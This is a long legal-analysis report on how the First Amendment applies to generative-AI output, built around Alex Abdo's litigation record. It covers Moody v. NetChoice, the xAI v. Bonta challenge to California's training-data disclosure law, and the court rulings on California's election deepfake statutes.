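# Alex Abdo on Whether the First Amendment Protects AI-Generated Content

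## Who Alex Abdo is, and the free-speech law that AI raises

Alex Abdo directs litigation at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute (the Institute), a non-profit organisation that brings lawsuits and publishes research on free speech and press freedom in the digital age. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. Courts and legislatures now have to work out whether it protects output, meaning the text, images, sound or video that a generative AI system produces. Abdo does not appear to have answered that question in public, but some of his work bears on it. He has signed an Institute brief about what AI companies must disclose and earlier briefs about social media, and he took part in a 2024 panel on AI-generated election content.

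### Abdo's work and his record on AI

Abdo spent eight years at the American Civil Liberties Union, where in 2015 he argued the appeal that led a federal court to invalidate the National Security Agency's call-records program. He moved to the Institute in 2017 and became its first litigation director two years later (*Alex Abdo Appointed Knight Institute's First Litigation Director*, 2019). According to the Institute's biographical page, *Alex Abdo*, he has had a part in most of its legal challenges. Two of those are close to this report's subject: the suit over President Trump's blocking of critics on Twitter, and a line of work on the legal threats that social media platforms have made against researchers who study them.

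Abdo's record on AI itself is short. The firmest evidence is an amicus brief, a written argument to a court from someone who is not a party to the case, that he signed with three colleagues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). In it, the Institute defends a California law on the disclosure of training data. The quotation in the Institute's press release, *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, is from Stephany Kim, a legal fellow, not Abdo. Abdo signed the brief as a lawyer for the Institute, so his signature is good evidence of the Institute's position but weaker evidence of his personal views.

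The source for Abdo's own words is the September 2024 panel on laws against AI-generated election content. He also gave an hour-long Zoom talk on April 28, 2026, the last in Carnegie Mellon University's *2026 IDeaS Center Spring Seminar Series* (2026), hosted by a centre that studies disinformation and extremism online. The talk might have been more revealing, but the university's announcement has a biography and no title or abstract, and no recording seems to be public, so we can't use it as evidence of his views on AI.

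No interview, post or press quotation of Abdo discussing chatbots has surfaced either. The Institute's list of his writings includes "Free Speech in Black Boxes" (2020) and pieces from January 2025 on Mark Zuckerberg and on Trump's "free speech" executive order. None of the titles mentions AI.

### What the First Amendment restrains

The First Amendment limits governments, not private companies. Suppose a developer, meaning a company that trains a generative AI system and offers it to the public, sets its chatbot to refuse all requests for campaign slogans. Users would have no constitutional complaint, but they might have one if a state legislature ordered the same refusal.

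Court judgments count as government action too, as the Supreme Court held in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964) after an Alabama official won a libel award against the newspaper. A private lawsuit against a chatbot company can therefore raise a free-speech question. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* suggests that civil suits may restrict users more than legislation does, because developers who fear broad liability will narrow what their models can output.

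Some speech falls outside the First Amendment whoever produces it. Defamation is one example, though under Sullivan a public official who sues must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Incitement is another, if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, adds bribery, extortion, false commercial advertising and criminal solicitation, and points out that such speech stays unprotected when it comes from AI.

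That resolves many cases, but not all. In Sunstein's example, a man named Jones asks a chatbot for a libellous statement about a neighbour. If Jones keeps the answer private, he has libelled nobody. If he posts it, a court can treat him like a journalist who repeats another journalist's libel, and ask what he knew about its truth. It is harder to assign liability when a system generates or spreads the falsehood without anyone like Jones involved. Sunstein admits that it is not yet clear what that would mean, or whom a plaintiff should sue.

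When the First Amendment protects speech, whether a law restricting that speech survives depends heavily on the kind of law it is. A content-based law applies to speech because of what it says. It faces strict scrutiny, under which the government must show a compelling interest and narrowly tailored means, and most laws fail. A content-neutral law burdens speech without regard to its message. It faces intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and a reasonably close fit between that interest and the law.

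Two older cases show how much depends on the classification. In Miami Herald v. Tornillo (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in any newspaper that criticised them. The duty arose from what the paper had printed, so the law was content-based. In the Turner Broadcasting cases of the 1990s, the Court upheld a federal rule that made cable companies carry local television stations. Although the rule burdened the companies' choice of channels, Congress wanted to preserve free television for the 40 percent of Americans without cable, whatever the stations broadcast, so the Court treated the rule as content-neutral.

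Sunstein separates out the most suspect kind of content-based law, one that picks a side. China's draft rules of April 2023 for generative AI, which he uses as an illustration, would have forbidden companies from making negative statements about the nation's leaders. An American law on that model would be viewpoint discrimination. A ban on all chatbot discussion of candidates in the month before an election would be content-based but would not take sides, and a rule that every chatbot session end after two hours would be content-neutral. (The last two examples are not Sunstein's.)

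### Speakers, listeners and the three people behind an output

Sunstein thinks that comparing AI to a vacuum cleaner, which has no rights, misses the point because a restriction on AI may still restrict people. The law can protect speech for the speaker's sake or for the listener's, and its protection of listeners has a longer history than one might expect.

In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back foreign mail that officials classed as communist political propaganda unless the addressee sent in a card asking for it. The Court found that the law burdened the addressee's rights, so it didn't need to decide whether a publisher abroad had any. In Stanley v. Georgia (1969), police had searched Stanley's home for evidence of illegal bookmaking and found obscene films. Georgia could have prosecuted someone for selling the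 films, because the First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity. But the Court held that the state could not punish Stanley for having them at home, partly because the Constitution protects a right to receive information and ideas.

So listeners' rights can support some protection even where the speaker's claim is absent or weak, which makes them the natural argument for protecting AI output. But people wrote the pamphlets and shot the films, so neither case establishes how a court should rule when nobody composed the words. Sunstein calls it an unanswered question whether the First Amendment protects people who want to read or hear something from AI, although he also argues that a viewpoint-based restriction on AI should fail, mainly for the sake of listeners.

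Three people might have a claim in any given output:

- The developer, who chose the training data and wrote the rules for how the system should respond.
- The user, who may be making something of their own with the system, such as a political cartoon.
- The listener, who reads, hears or sees the result. This is often the user again, as when someone asks a chatbot to explain a tax bill.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, relies on all three. It warns that if output had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. That is a strong argument against denying all protection, but a weaker one for treating every output as the developer's own speech, since such a ban would injure listeners whether or not the company had said anything. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took a middle position at a September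 2026 panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026). Iorio sees government control over what people read as the largest danger and considers some of what developers do expressive, but thinks no extreme answer works.

Whose right is at stake matters in practice. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, the judge let a chatbot company invoke its users' rights. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reported that the judge declined to rule on whether the output was speech.

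The Knight First Amendment Institute does use listeners' rights in its own litigation. In October 2026 it sued over the White House's exclusion of journalists, on behalf of people who depend on their reporting. But the speakers in that case are human reporters, and the Institute does not list Abdo among the lawyers on it. The suit is therefore weak evidence of the Institute's position on AI, and even weaker evidence of Abdo's.

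### Moody v. NetChoice

The U.S. Supreme Court has come closest to these questions in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), a case about social media. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large platforms could remove, rank or label users' posts, and required platforms to give users reasons when they took down or altered a post. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, sued along with another industry group. One federal appeals court kept most of Florida's law on hold, while another let Texas's law stand, reasoning that content moderation is "not speech."

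The Supreme Court sent both cases back without a final ruling on either law. NetChoice had asked the courts to strike the laws down as a whole, which requires showing that a substantial number of a law's applications are unconstitutional relative to its legitimate ones. Neither appeals court had worked out what the laws covered beyond the main feeds (direct messaging, for instance).

Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion nonetheless rejected the view that moderation is not speech. A company that compiles other people's speech into an expressive product of its own has First Amendment protection when the government orders it to include messages it would rather leave out, even if it excludes very little. A state cannot justify such an order as a way to get a better balance of views. Texas had offered that justification, so the Court thought its law would probably fail as applied to the main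 feeds, even under intermediate scrutiny.

A developer can draw some support from Moody, but Facebook's News Feed arranges posts that people wrote, whereas a chatbot composes new text. The developer therefore has to argue that selecting data and writing rules for a model resemble an editor's choices closely enough.

In a footnote quoted in a post on Reason's Volokh Conspiracy blog, Kagan's majority opinion also set aside feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without any content standards of the platform's own. *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* says it is unclear what happens when an algorithm does both, mostly following users' preferences but also screening for rule violations. The feeds that the Court described were mixed in this way. The Court shielded the platforms' enforcement of their own policies, but it did not say whether the preference-driven part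 gets the same treatment. Chatbots are also mixed, because they follow the user's prompt within limits that the developer has set.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority in full and wrote separately about automation. She asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners simply tell an AI tool to remove hateful content and a large language model decides what counts as hateful. This may have been the first mention of large language models in a Supreme Court opinion, according to the blog post *NetChoice's First Amendment Litigation Adventures Approved for a Second Season*. Barrett was asking about AI that sorts human posts, but the doubt seems at least as serious for text that no human wrote. A developer could reply that its detailed written rules are the human choice. Barrett was one of only five justices who joined the part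 of the opinion that applied the principles to the feeds, so a future majority may well need an answer that satisfies her.

Abdo signed the Knight First Amendment Institute's brief in the case (2023), and its cover lists him with Scott Wilkens, Ramya Krishnan and Jameel Jaffer. He had also signed the Institute's 2021 appeals court brief against Florida's law. The 2023 press release, *In Cases Involving Florida and Texas Social Media Laws, Knight Institute Urges...*, quotes only Jaffer and Wilkens.

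The Institute supported neither side. It rejected the states' claim that moderation has nothing to do with the First Amendment and the platforms' claim that any law affecting moderation must face strict scrutiny or be struck down outright. It argued that platforms exercise editorial judgment when they enforce community standards or attach warning labels, and that the Constitution protects that judgment. But it said courts should apply strict scrutiny only to content-based laws and intermediate scrutiny to the rest. It also said courts should look at the specific activity a law regulates, because a company can be an editor in one part of its business and not in another. It gave the example of the Associated Press, which edits news but in 1937 lost its challenge to an order to rehire an editor it had fired for union activity.

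The Institute also thought the comparison with newspapers had limits. A newspaper commissions or picks what it prints. The Institute's brief compared the roughly 150 articles a day that the New York Times published online with the more than a billion stories shared on Facebook, and noted that readers attribute articles to the paper but do not generally attribute posts to the platform. The Institute argued that these differences could reduce the burden a law places on a platform's judgment, or strengthen the government's reasons for the law. The Court, however, said that carrying most posts made no significant First Amendment difference. The Institute and the Court agreed that Texas's limits on moderation could not survive even intermediate scrutiny, but the Institute faulted the states mainly for failing to prove a specific harm or a close fit, while the Court held that Texas's aim was itself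 illegitimate.

The brief concerned companies that host other people's speech, so Abdo's signature on it doesn't show how he would classify a system that writes its own. Someone could still apply the brief's reasoning to chatbots by asking whether each thing a developer does involves editorial judgment.

In the other half of the brief, the Institute wanted disclosure requirements judged by a more forgiving test, which comes from Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising. Under Zauderer, the government may require a business to publish purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services, unless the requirement is unjustified or unduly burdens speech. The Institute argued that the test suits even companies whose business is expression, because the government needs a stronger justification as the burden on speech grows. It therefore asked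 the Court to uphold Texas's requirement that platforms explain their moderation decisions to users, and to strike down Florida's more demanding one.

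## A California law on disclosing training data: xAI v. Bonta

Abdo's name is on a First Amendment brief about generative AI that the Knight First Amendment Institute filed in xAI v. Bonta on July 22, 2026. The case challenges a California law that requires developers to publish facts about their training data. The law raises an easier free-speech question than a limit on what a chatbot may say, because it doesn't restrict output. The two sides still disagree about which legal test applies, and the choice of test may well decide the case.

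### What the law requires

California's governor signed Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) in September 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems that Californians can use, including free ones, and reaches back to releases from January 2022. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets it used on its own website. The summary has to address twelve topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* sets out. They include:

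- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the number of data points, which the developer may give as a range
- whether the data includes anything under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- whether they contain personal information
- whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
- whether the developer used synthetic data, which a computer generates.

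AB 2013 doesn't require developers to hand over their datasets, identify proprietary algorithms or reveal source code (Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, *Brief of Amici Curiae*, 2026). That separate brief supports California and comes from a non-profit and 28 scholars and groups. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's chatbot, Grok, was trained on one of their drawings. The summary might name a dataset and a collection period to check, but AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works. OpenAI's summary shows how general an answer can be. It lists public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives around 2018 as the start of collection.

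AB 2013 exempts systems that serve only security, aircraft operation or national defence. It has no exemption for small companies and sets no penalty of its own. A legislative committee thought the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

### The suit and the three tests

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now SpaceXAI), sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would block enforcement against it while the case went on. The request, *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), makes three constitutional claims: that AB 2013 compels xAI to speak, that it takes xAI's trade secrets without compensation, and that its wording is too vague. xAI called the duty to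 publish both content-based and viewpoint-based, which would bring strict scrutiny. It added that the law would fail any test, because consumers want to know how a model performs and only rivals can make use of technical facts about its data.

Courts have three main tests for a law that compels a company to publish facts. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that the same disclosure rule can be much more likely to be upheld under one test than another.

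| Test | When the law survives | Who favours it here |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | It serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored | xAI |
| Central Hudson (1980) | It directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | The trial judge |
| Zauderer (1985) | It requires purely factual, uncontroversial statements, reasonably related to a substantial interest, without undue burden | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and, in substance, the Institute |

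In Zauderer, Ohio required lawyers who advertised contingency fees to say whether a client who lost would still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the rule. It reasoned that the First Amendment protects advertising mainly because consumers benefit from the information, so an advertiser has only a minimal interest in holding facts back. Strict scrutiny instead presumes that the government cannot override a speaker's choice to stay silent, even when it wants only true facts.

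Most disclosure laws survive once a court applies Zauderer, but courts have become more reluctant to apply it. In NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), the Supreme Court refused to use the test for notices that California required of crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion is a controversial topic. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has since applied strict scrutiny to a law that made social media companies report on subjects such as hate speech and misinformation, and to another that made online services report on their risks to children. But in 2019 it used Zauderer to uphold a city's rule that phone shops warn customers about radiation.

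Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are informally sorting these laws. Judges seem more comfortable with a rule that makes a company tell users how its product works than with one that makes it call the product harmful. If so, AB 2013 has a fairly good chance in court. It requires companies to disclose facts about where their data came from, and LawAI, a legal research group, notes that it does not require any report on bias.

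### Why the judge refused to block the law

Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on March 4, 2026. He first asked whether the disclosures were commercial speech, because strict scrutiny would apply if they were not. Commercial speech usually means speech that proposes a sale, which a training-data summary does not do. But the Ninth Circuit had extended the category to compelled disclosures that inform people about an actual or potential transaction. Bernal thought AB 2013's disclosures fit this category because the summaries help people choose between models. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes him as saying that a consumer might want to know whether a model's training included certain medical data before relying on the model.

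xAI had argued that California was really trying to influence output by exposing supposedly biased data. Bernal replied that the language about bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute suggested a plan to censor models. He accepted that some people might choose a model because of the politics they saw in its data, but said consumers were entitled to do so.

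He then chose Central Hudson over Zauderer. He was inclined to think that AB 2013 would pass Zauderer, the milder test, but the Supreme Court has rarely used it outside misleading advertising. Under Central Hudson, he found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. He left open whether the summaries would help consumers with important decisions, and whether California had demanded more than it needed. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", but an injunction requires a likelihood. He also found xAI unlikely to succeed, at this stage, on its other two claims. He therefore denied the injunction, though his reasoning leaves xAI a real chance of winning later in the case.

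### The Institute's argument

The Institute joined in on appeal, with the brief that Abdo signed alongside Stephany Kim, Jake Karr and Xiangnong (George) Wang.

The Knight First Amendment Institute begins with the public's need to know about generative AI, which is becoming part of people's online lives. The large companies that build it control what outsiders can learn about how the systems work and how they affect the information people receive. The Institute says these companies hold information monopolies, and that transparency laws can disrupt those monopolies and let people make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens."

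The Institute argues that when a law promotes the free flow of accurate information about a commercial product, courts should review it under a relaxed standard that gives governments substantial leeway. The Institute doesn't name the standard in its summary of the brief, but the description matches Zauderer, which it also wanted the Supreme Court to use in Moody v. NetChoice.

Finally, the Institute applies the standard to AB 2013. It says the law advances California's interest in informing users and "does not appear to impose an undue burden" on xAI's speech. The wording is cautious because the Institute only had to argue that xAI, which is asking for an injunction, hadn't met its burden of showing that the law probably violates the First Amendment. The text of AB 2013 gives some support to the claim that the law doesn't unduly burden speech, since it calls for a high-level summary and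 accepts ranges and estimates.

The appeal to citizens may be the riskier part. Courts give commercial speech less protection so that buyers can get the information they need. If people mainly used the summaries to judge a company's politics, xAI could compare them with the social media reports that the Ninth Circuit put under strict scrutiny.

Abdo was interested in opaque technology before this case. He published "Free Speech in Black Boxes" in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. A black box is a system whose workings outsiders can't inspect. We can't infer his view of training data from that title or from his earlier work on social media platforms.

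### xAI's reply

xAI made its case at length in a dispute about drug prices. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report how they set prices, and xAI says that Bernal felt bound by the broad definition of commercial speech in that decision. Three weeks after losing before Bernal, xAI urged the Supreme Court to review the Oregon ruling in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026).

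xAI's best argument is that AB 2013 applies even to a company that has said nothing about its datasets, so there is no advertisement to correct. The lawyers in Zauderer had chosen to advertise. Because a state can ban a misleading advertisement outright, requiring the advertiser to add a fact is less restrictive. xAI says that Central Hudson doesn't fit either, since the Supreme Court designed it for restrictions on commercial speech and has never used it for orders to speak.

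The narrow view of Zauderer is a serious reading of the Supreme Court's cases, but Sokhansanj and Arnold call it a minority position. Lower courts have applied the test to sugar warnings and to country-of-origin labels on meat. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology compares the training-data summary to an ingredient label, which a food company has to print whether or not it advertises. xAI acknowledges that health and safety warnings may be a special case because of their long history. The ingredient comparison helps California more than a comparison with cigarette warnings would, because a list of data sources is not a warning.

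xAI also asks where the state's power would end. Shoppers would love to know how Hermès decides who may buy a Birkin bag, or how many hours a junior banker at Goldman Sachs works, and on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning a state could demand both. xAI calls the reasoning circular, because consumers' interest in a fact both makes the disclosure commercial speech and justifies the demand for it. I don't think the Institute's

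 undue-burden condition fully answers this, since it limits how heavy a demand can be but not which facts a state may demand. Bernal accepted that consumer curiosity alone is generally not enough. At the appeal hearing, Popular AI reports, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the power to demand information ends.

Another of xAI's arguments is weaker. xAI says that the Ninth Circuit would surely have applied strict scrutiny if Oregon had banned drug companies from explaining their prices, and that an order to explain them should therefore face the same test. But the Supreme Court passage that xAI quotes equates compelled speech with compelled silence "in the context of fully protected expression", and the parties dispute whether a product disclosure is fully protected.

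xAI argues that the law burdens it by forcing it to reveal trade secrets. It says that the sources and size of its datasets, and its methods for cleaning them, help set its models apart. It gives legal data as an example. Many developers might collect material from court websites, but one that also used less obvious sources, or assembled briefs on common legal questions, could train a better legal model. A rival that learned about those sources could obtain them too. xAI makes its employees sign confidentiality terms and gives them access only to the datasets they need. Publication would permanently end that secrecy. xAI presents this mainly as a taking of property, but it also matters to the speech claim, because losing a competitive advantage is a much heavier burden than writing a summary.

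California answers that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. xAI helped the state's case at the end of December 2025 by posting a limited disclosure that, by xAI's own account, reveals no trade secrets. xAI worries that California will find this disclosure inadequate and demand more, and it says in its reply brief that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. Much of the dispute about burden therefore depends on how much detail a "high-level summary" needs.

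### The appeal and its reach

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal, No. 26-1591, on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision as of November 28, according to Popular AI. Bernal has paused the proceedings in his court, and developers must still post their summaries. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a win for California would not end the case, but the legal test the judges choose would probably shape the rest of it.

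That choice could also affect other transparency laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* lists New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 53, which makes developers of the most advanced models publish safety frameworks and information about how they assess risk. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer on the ingredient-label brief, expects California to win. But a broad ruling for xAI could endanger nearly any disclosure law, and even Bernal's intermediate test gives companies more grounds to sue than Zauderer would. The Institute's argument may also be harder to use to defend a law like SB 53, because assessing risk takes judgement and the Ninth Circuit has already been hostile to compelled reports on risks to children.

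Even without a First Amendment ruling, Congress could preempt AB 2013 by passing a federal law that overrides it. The Institute opposed federal preemption of state AI laws in November 2025.

### Why the case need not settle the status of output

A court can decide xAI v. Bonta without deciding whether output is speech. AB 2013 requires a developer to publish a statement about its product but doesn't prohibit any of the product's answers. The Ninth Circuit could hold that the First Amendment fully protects everything Grok produces and still uphold the law. The Institute made a similar argument about social media platforms in Moody. Its argument for AB 2013 doesn't depend on whether output is protected, so Abdo's signature doesn't commit him to a view on that question.

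xAI's viewpoint claim could still bring its models' output into the case. If California wanted to embarrass companies into training on different data, it would be trying to change their models' output, and a court might have to consider how far the First Amendment protects that output. Bernal saw no sign of such a plan in the statute. xAI can keep looking for evidence of one as the case goes on, and it already cites a state Senate analysis, according to which the documentation would help identify and mitigate biases.

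## Laws against AI-generated election content

California's training-data law doesn't restrict what a developer's chatbot can output, but laws against election deepfakes (realistic but false images, recordings or videos of real people) do restrict speech. Still, deepfake laws raise an easier First Amendment question than a law about chatbots, because the speaker is usually a person who used AI to make a political point.

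### The September 2024 panel

Abdo's one public discussion in this area was a panel on September 17, 2024, at an online conference run by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Stand Together Trust. *Free Speech on the Ballot* (2024) was billed as covering generative AI, synthetic content, and whether First Amendment doctrine needed to adapt. But in the rough transcript, Center for Democracy and Technology's *Future of Speech Online* (2024), Abdo never mentions AI and instead discusses transparency laws and government pressure on social media platforms.

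The first topic came from Murthy v. Missouri (2024), in which two states and five social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. Abdo thought the Court was right. He said Facebook has a First Amendment right to agree with the government, so officials may persuade a platform but not coerce it. He compared such persuasion to an official calling the New York Times to complain about a misquotation.

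Lee Rowland of the National Coalition Against Censorship was more worried, because if only coercion counts, officials can get protected speech taken down whenever a large company is willing to help. Abdo shared some of that concern but blamed the concentration of power in a few platforms, and he wanted people to be able to claim damages for past coercion. David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law disputed Rowland's account of the facts, saying platforms had sometimes refused the government's requests.

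Abdo came closest to election content when he discussed the FBI. He praised its new guidance on contacting platforms but thought its definition of foreign malign influence was far too broad. As he read it, the definition could cover a European citizen's op-ed about American surveillance.

His comments on transparency are more useful because they show, in his own words, that he holds part of the view in the xAI brief. He said the Supreme Court rightly recognised in Moody that the Zauderer test can apply even to companies that make expressive decisions. He described the test's purpose as giving consumers the information they need to understand products and services, and he thought the Ninth Circuit had recently read the test too narrowly. However, he did not discuss training data. He also hoped future laws would focus on giving researchers data rather than on making platforms explain their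 moderation policies.

Only Brody brought up AI regulation, at the end of the session. He wanted companies to test automated decision systems for bias and publish the results, and he feared that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would put such rules at risk. Time ran out before Abdo could respond.

### California's two laws

On the day of the panel, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on election deepfakes, AB 2839 and AB 2655. Newsom had promised a law that July, after Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign ad for Kamala Harris with the word "parody" in its title. In the video, an AI imitation of Harris's voice called her a "deep state puppet" and "the ultimate diversity hire." Elon Musk reposted the video, which drew more than 100 million views, and Newsom said it should be illegal. Kohls's lawyers sued minutes after Newsom signed the bills, according to Hamilton Lincoln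 Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*. The satirical website The Babylon Bee, the video platform Rumble and Musk's X Corp. later brought challenges too.

Both laws covered "materially deceptive" content, meaning digitally created or altered audio or visual media that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. The definition doesn't require AI, so a fake made with ordinary editing software would also count.

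| | AB 2839 | AB 2655 |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | People who make or share the content | Platforms with at least a million users in California |
| Main rule | No fakes likely to harm a candidate's prospects or falsely undermine confidence in an election | Take reports from users, then remove or label fakes |
| Parody | Allowed with a label | Exempt, but the law doesn't define it |
| Who may sue | The government and anyone who receives the content | Candidates, officials and government lawyers |
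| Ground of the ruling | First Amendment and vagueness | Section 230, a federal statute |

AB 2655 required platforms to respond to each report within 36 hours and to remove covered content within 72 hours if it appeared in the 120 days before an election. They had to label some content outside that window as manipulated and not authentic. A platform was liable only if it knew that the content met the law's criteria or recklessly disregarded that fact.

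### A parodist who uses AI

Kohls is an ordinary speaker for First Amendment purposes. He made a video about a presidential candidate, called it a parody and published it under his own account, and the software supplied a voice. FIRE, a free-speech group, argues that the Constitution protects people who communicate through AI just as it protects people who use a printing press or a megaphone. Nobody has to decide whether a machine can speak, or whether the company that built the voice tool was saying anything. (It gets harder as the human contributes less, and hardest with AI agents that campaign without a human author.)

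California's best argument is that deepfakes can deceive voters. Voters can ask who is behind a written accusation against a candidate, but they may think there is nothing left to check when they hear what sounds like the candidate's own voice. The state pointed to robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, in which a voice resembling President Biden's urged people not to vote. Its expert said that political deepfakes stick with people and spread too fast for governments to correct. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reported that the state called the deepfakes unprotected lies that cause "specific tangible harms." Listeners' rights don't clearly favour either side, because voters have an interest both in hearing parody and in not being fooled by it.

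Judge John Mendez accepted much of this. He had temporarily blocked AB 2839 in October 2024, calling most of it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" (Associated Press, 2024). In his *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), he agreed that political deepfakes threaten elections and that California has a compelling interest in regulating them. But both sides accepted that strict scrutiny applied, so the state also had to use the least restrictive means, and Mendez found that it had not.

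He found that the law covered far more than the kinds of lies the First Amendment leaves unprotected. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the Supreme Court held that even a knowing falsehood can be protected speech. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was harmed as a result, and only a person harmed by a defamatory statement can sue over it. AB 2839 required only that harm be reasonably likely, and it let almost anyone who received the content sue, even over a repost. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported the state, compared the law to bans on impersonating officials but conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly."

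Mendez also treated the law as viewpoint discrimination because it punished fakes that were likely to hurt a candidate but not fakes that were likely to help one. For example, someone could be sued over a fabricated video of a candidate taking a bribe, but not over one of the same candidate rescuing a drowning child.

He then listed narrower options. California could ban false statements about when, where or how to vote, or lies that actually interfere with voting. It could allow only candidates harmed by unprotected lies to sue. It could also pay for public education, or rely on fact-checking and tools such as X's Community Notes, which let users add corrections to posts. A law against interfering with voters might well cover the New Hampshire robocalls, so the state's most vivid example doesn't show that it needed a law as broad as AB 2839.

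The exception for parody didn't save the law. A creator had to state that the work "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody," in text so large that it could fill the screen. Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke." California replied that labelled parody was legal and that the label was only a disclosure. But the label would have put the state's words inside Kohls's own political speech, unlike the training-data summary in xAI v. Bonta, which is separate from anything a chatbot says.

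Mendez also found the law too vague. He gave the example of a fake video in which a candidate calls for open borders, which might please the candidate's base and repel other voters. At the hearing, the state's lawyer took no position on whether the Harris video was illegal, so Kohls could hardly have known whether it was.

The final order bars California from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, a lawyer who wanted to share such material. It doesn't formally protect anyone else, though others could rely on its reasoning. That reasoning may apply in other states, since Stewart and Littau (2026), in *The Right to Lie with AI?*, count 20 states with laws against false AI media of candidates and find strong protection for false political speech under Alvarez. Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that Judge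 Susan Watters ruled for a political action committee in September 2026 in a dispute over another new deepfake law.

### The platform law and the appeal

Mendez struck down AB 2655 for a different reason, announcing from the bench on August 5, 2025, that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act overrode the whole statute, according to Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025). Section 230 generally bars courts from holding an online platform liable as the publisher of what its users post. Mendez reasoned that removing a post is something publishers do, that adding a label resembles editing, and that the duty to take reports depended on the removal and labeling duties.

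He also thought platforms would find the law nearly impossible to follow. At least 866 people would count as candidates in the 2026 elections, and a platform would need to know what each had really said. Rumble's users upload about 12,000 hours of video a day, and its staff review content by hand, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026). The law didn't penalize platforms for removing too much, so a cautious platform would have deleted most of what people reported.

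Mendez resolved the challenge to AB 2655 under Section 230, so he did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. California agreed not to enforce the law against any online service while the judgment stands, and the creators agreed to leave their constitutional claims undecided.

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025, and the case, No. 25-6138, concerns only AB 2655. The state filed its opening brief in January 2026, and its opponents answered on March 11. As of early December, the court seems not to have heard argument or ruled.

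California makes three main arguments, which X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) quotes and disputes. First, California says that platforms have no editorial discretion over content the law covers, so the law doesn't treat them as publishers. X answers that Section 230 prevents the state from taking away a publisher's discretion, and that platforms would still have to judge which posts the law covers. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) adds that California's logic would excuse any interference with moderation as long as the rule was absolute. That objection seems right, and it makes this the state's weakest argument.

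Second, California argues that platforms need not actively monitor what users post. X points to a clause that requires them to find and remove copies of material they have already taken down. Third, California says it is enforcing only a general duty to follow the law. X replies that, on that theory, any statute could escape Section 230.

If the Ninth Circuit reverses, the agreement not to enforce AB 2655 ends and the free-speech claims come back. Kohls and several other challengers have also asked the court to strike down the law now on First Amendment grounds. They say California conceded in the lower court that strict scrutiny applies. Abdo doesn't appear to have commented publicly on either law.

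### The Institute's research on election deepfakes

A state that wants to restrict political speech has to show a real problem, and research published by the Knight First Amendment Institute suggests that people exaggerated the problem of AI-generated election content. The main study, *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, covers every case in WIRED magazine's database of known AI use in elections around the world in 2024. For each case, they determined what the AI was used for and estimated the cost of making similar content without it.

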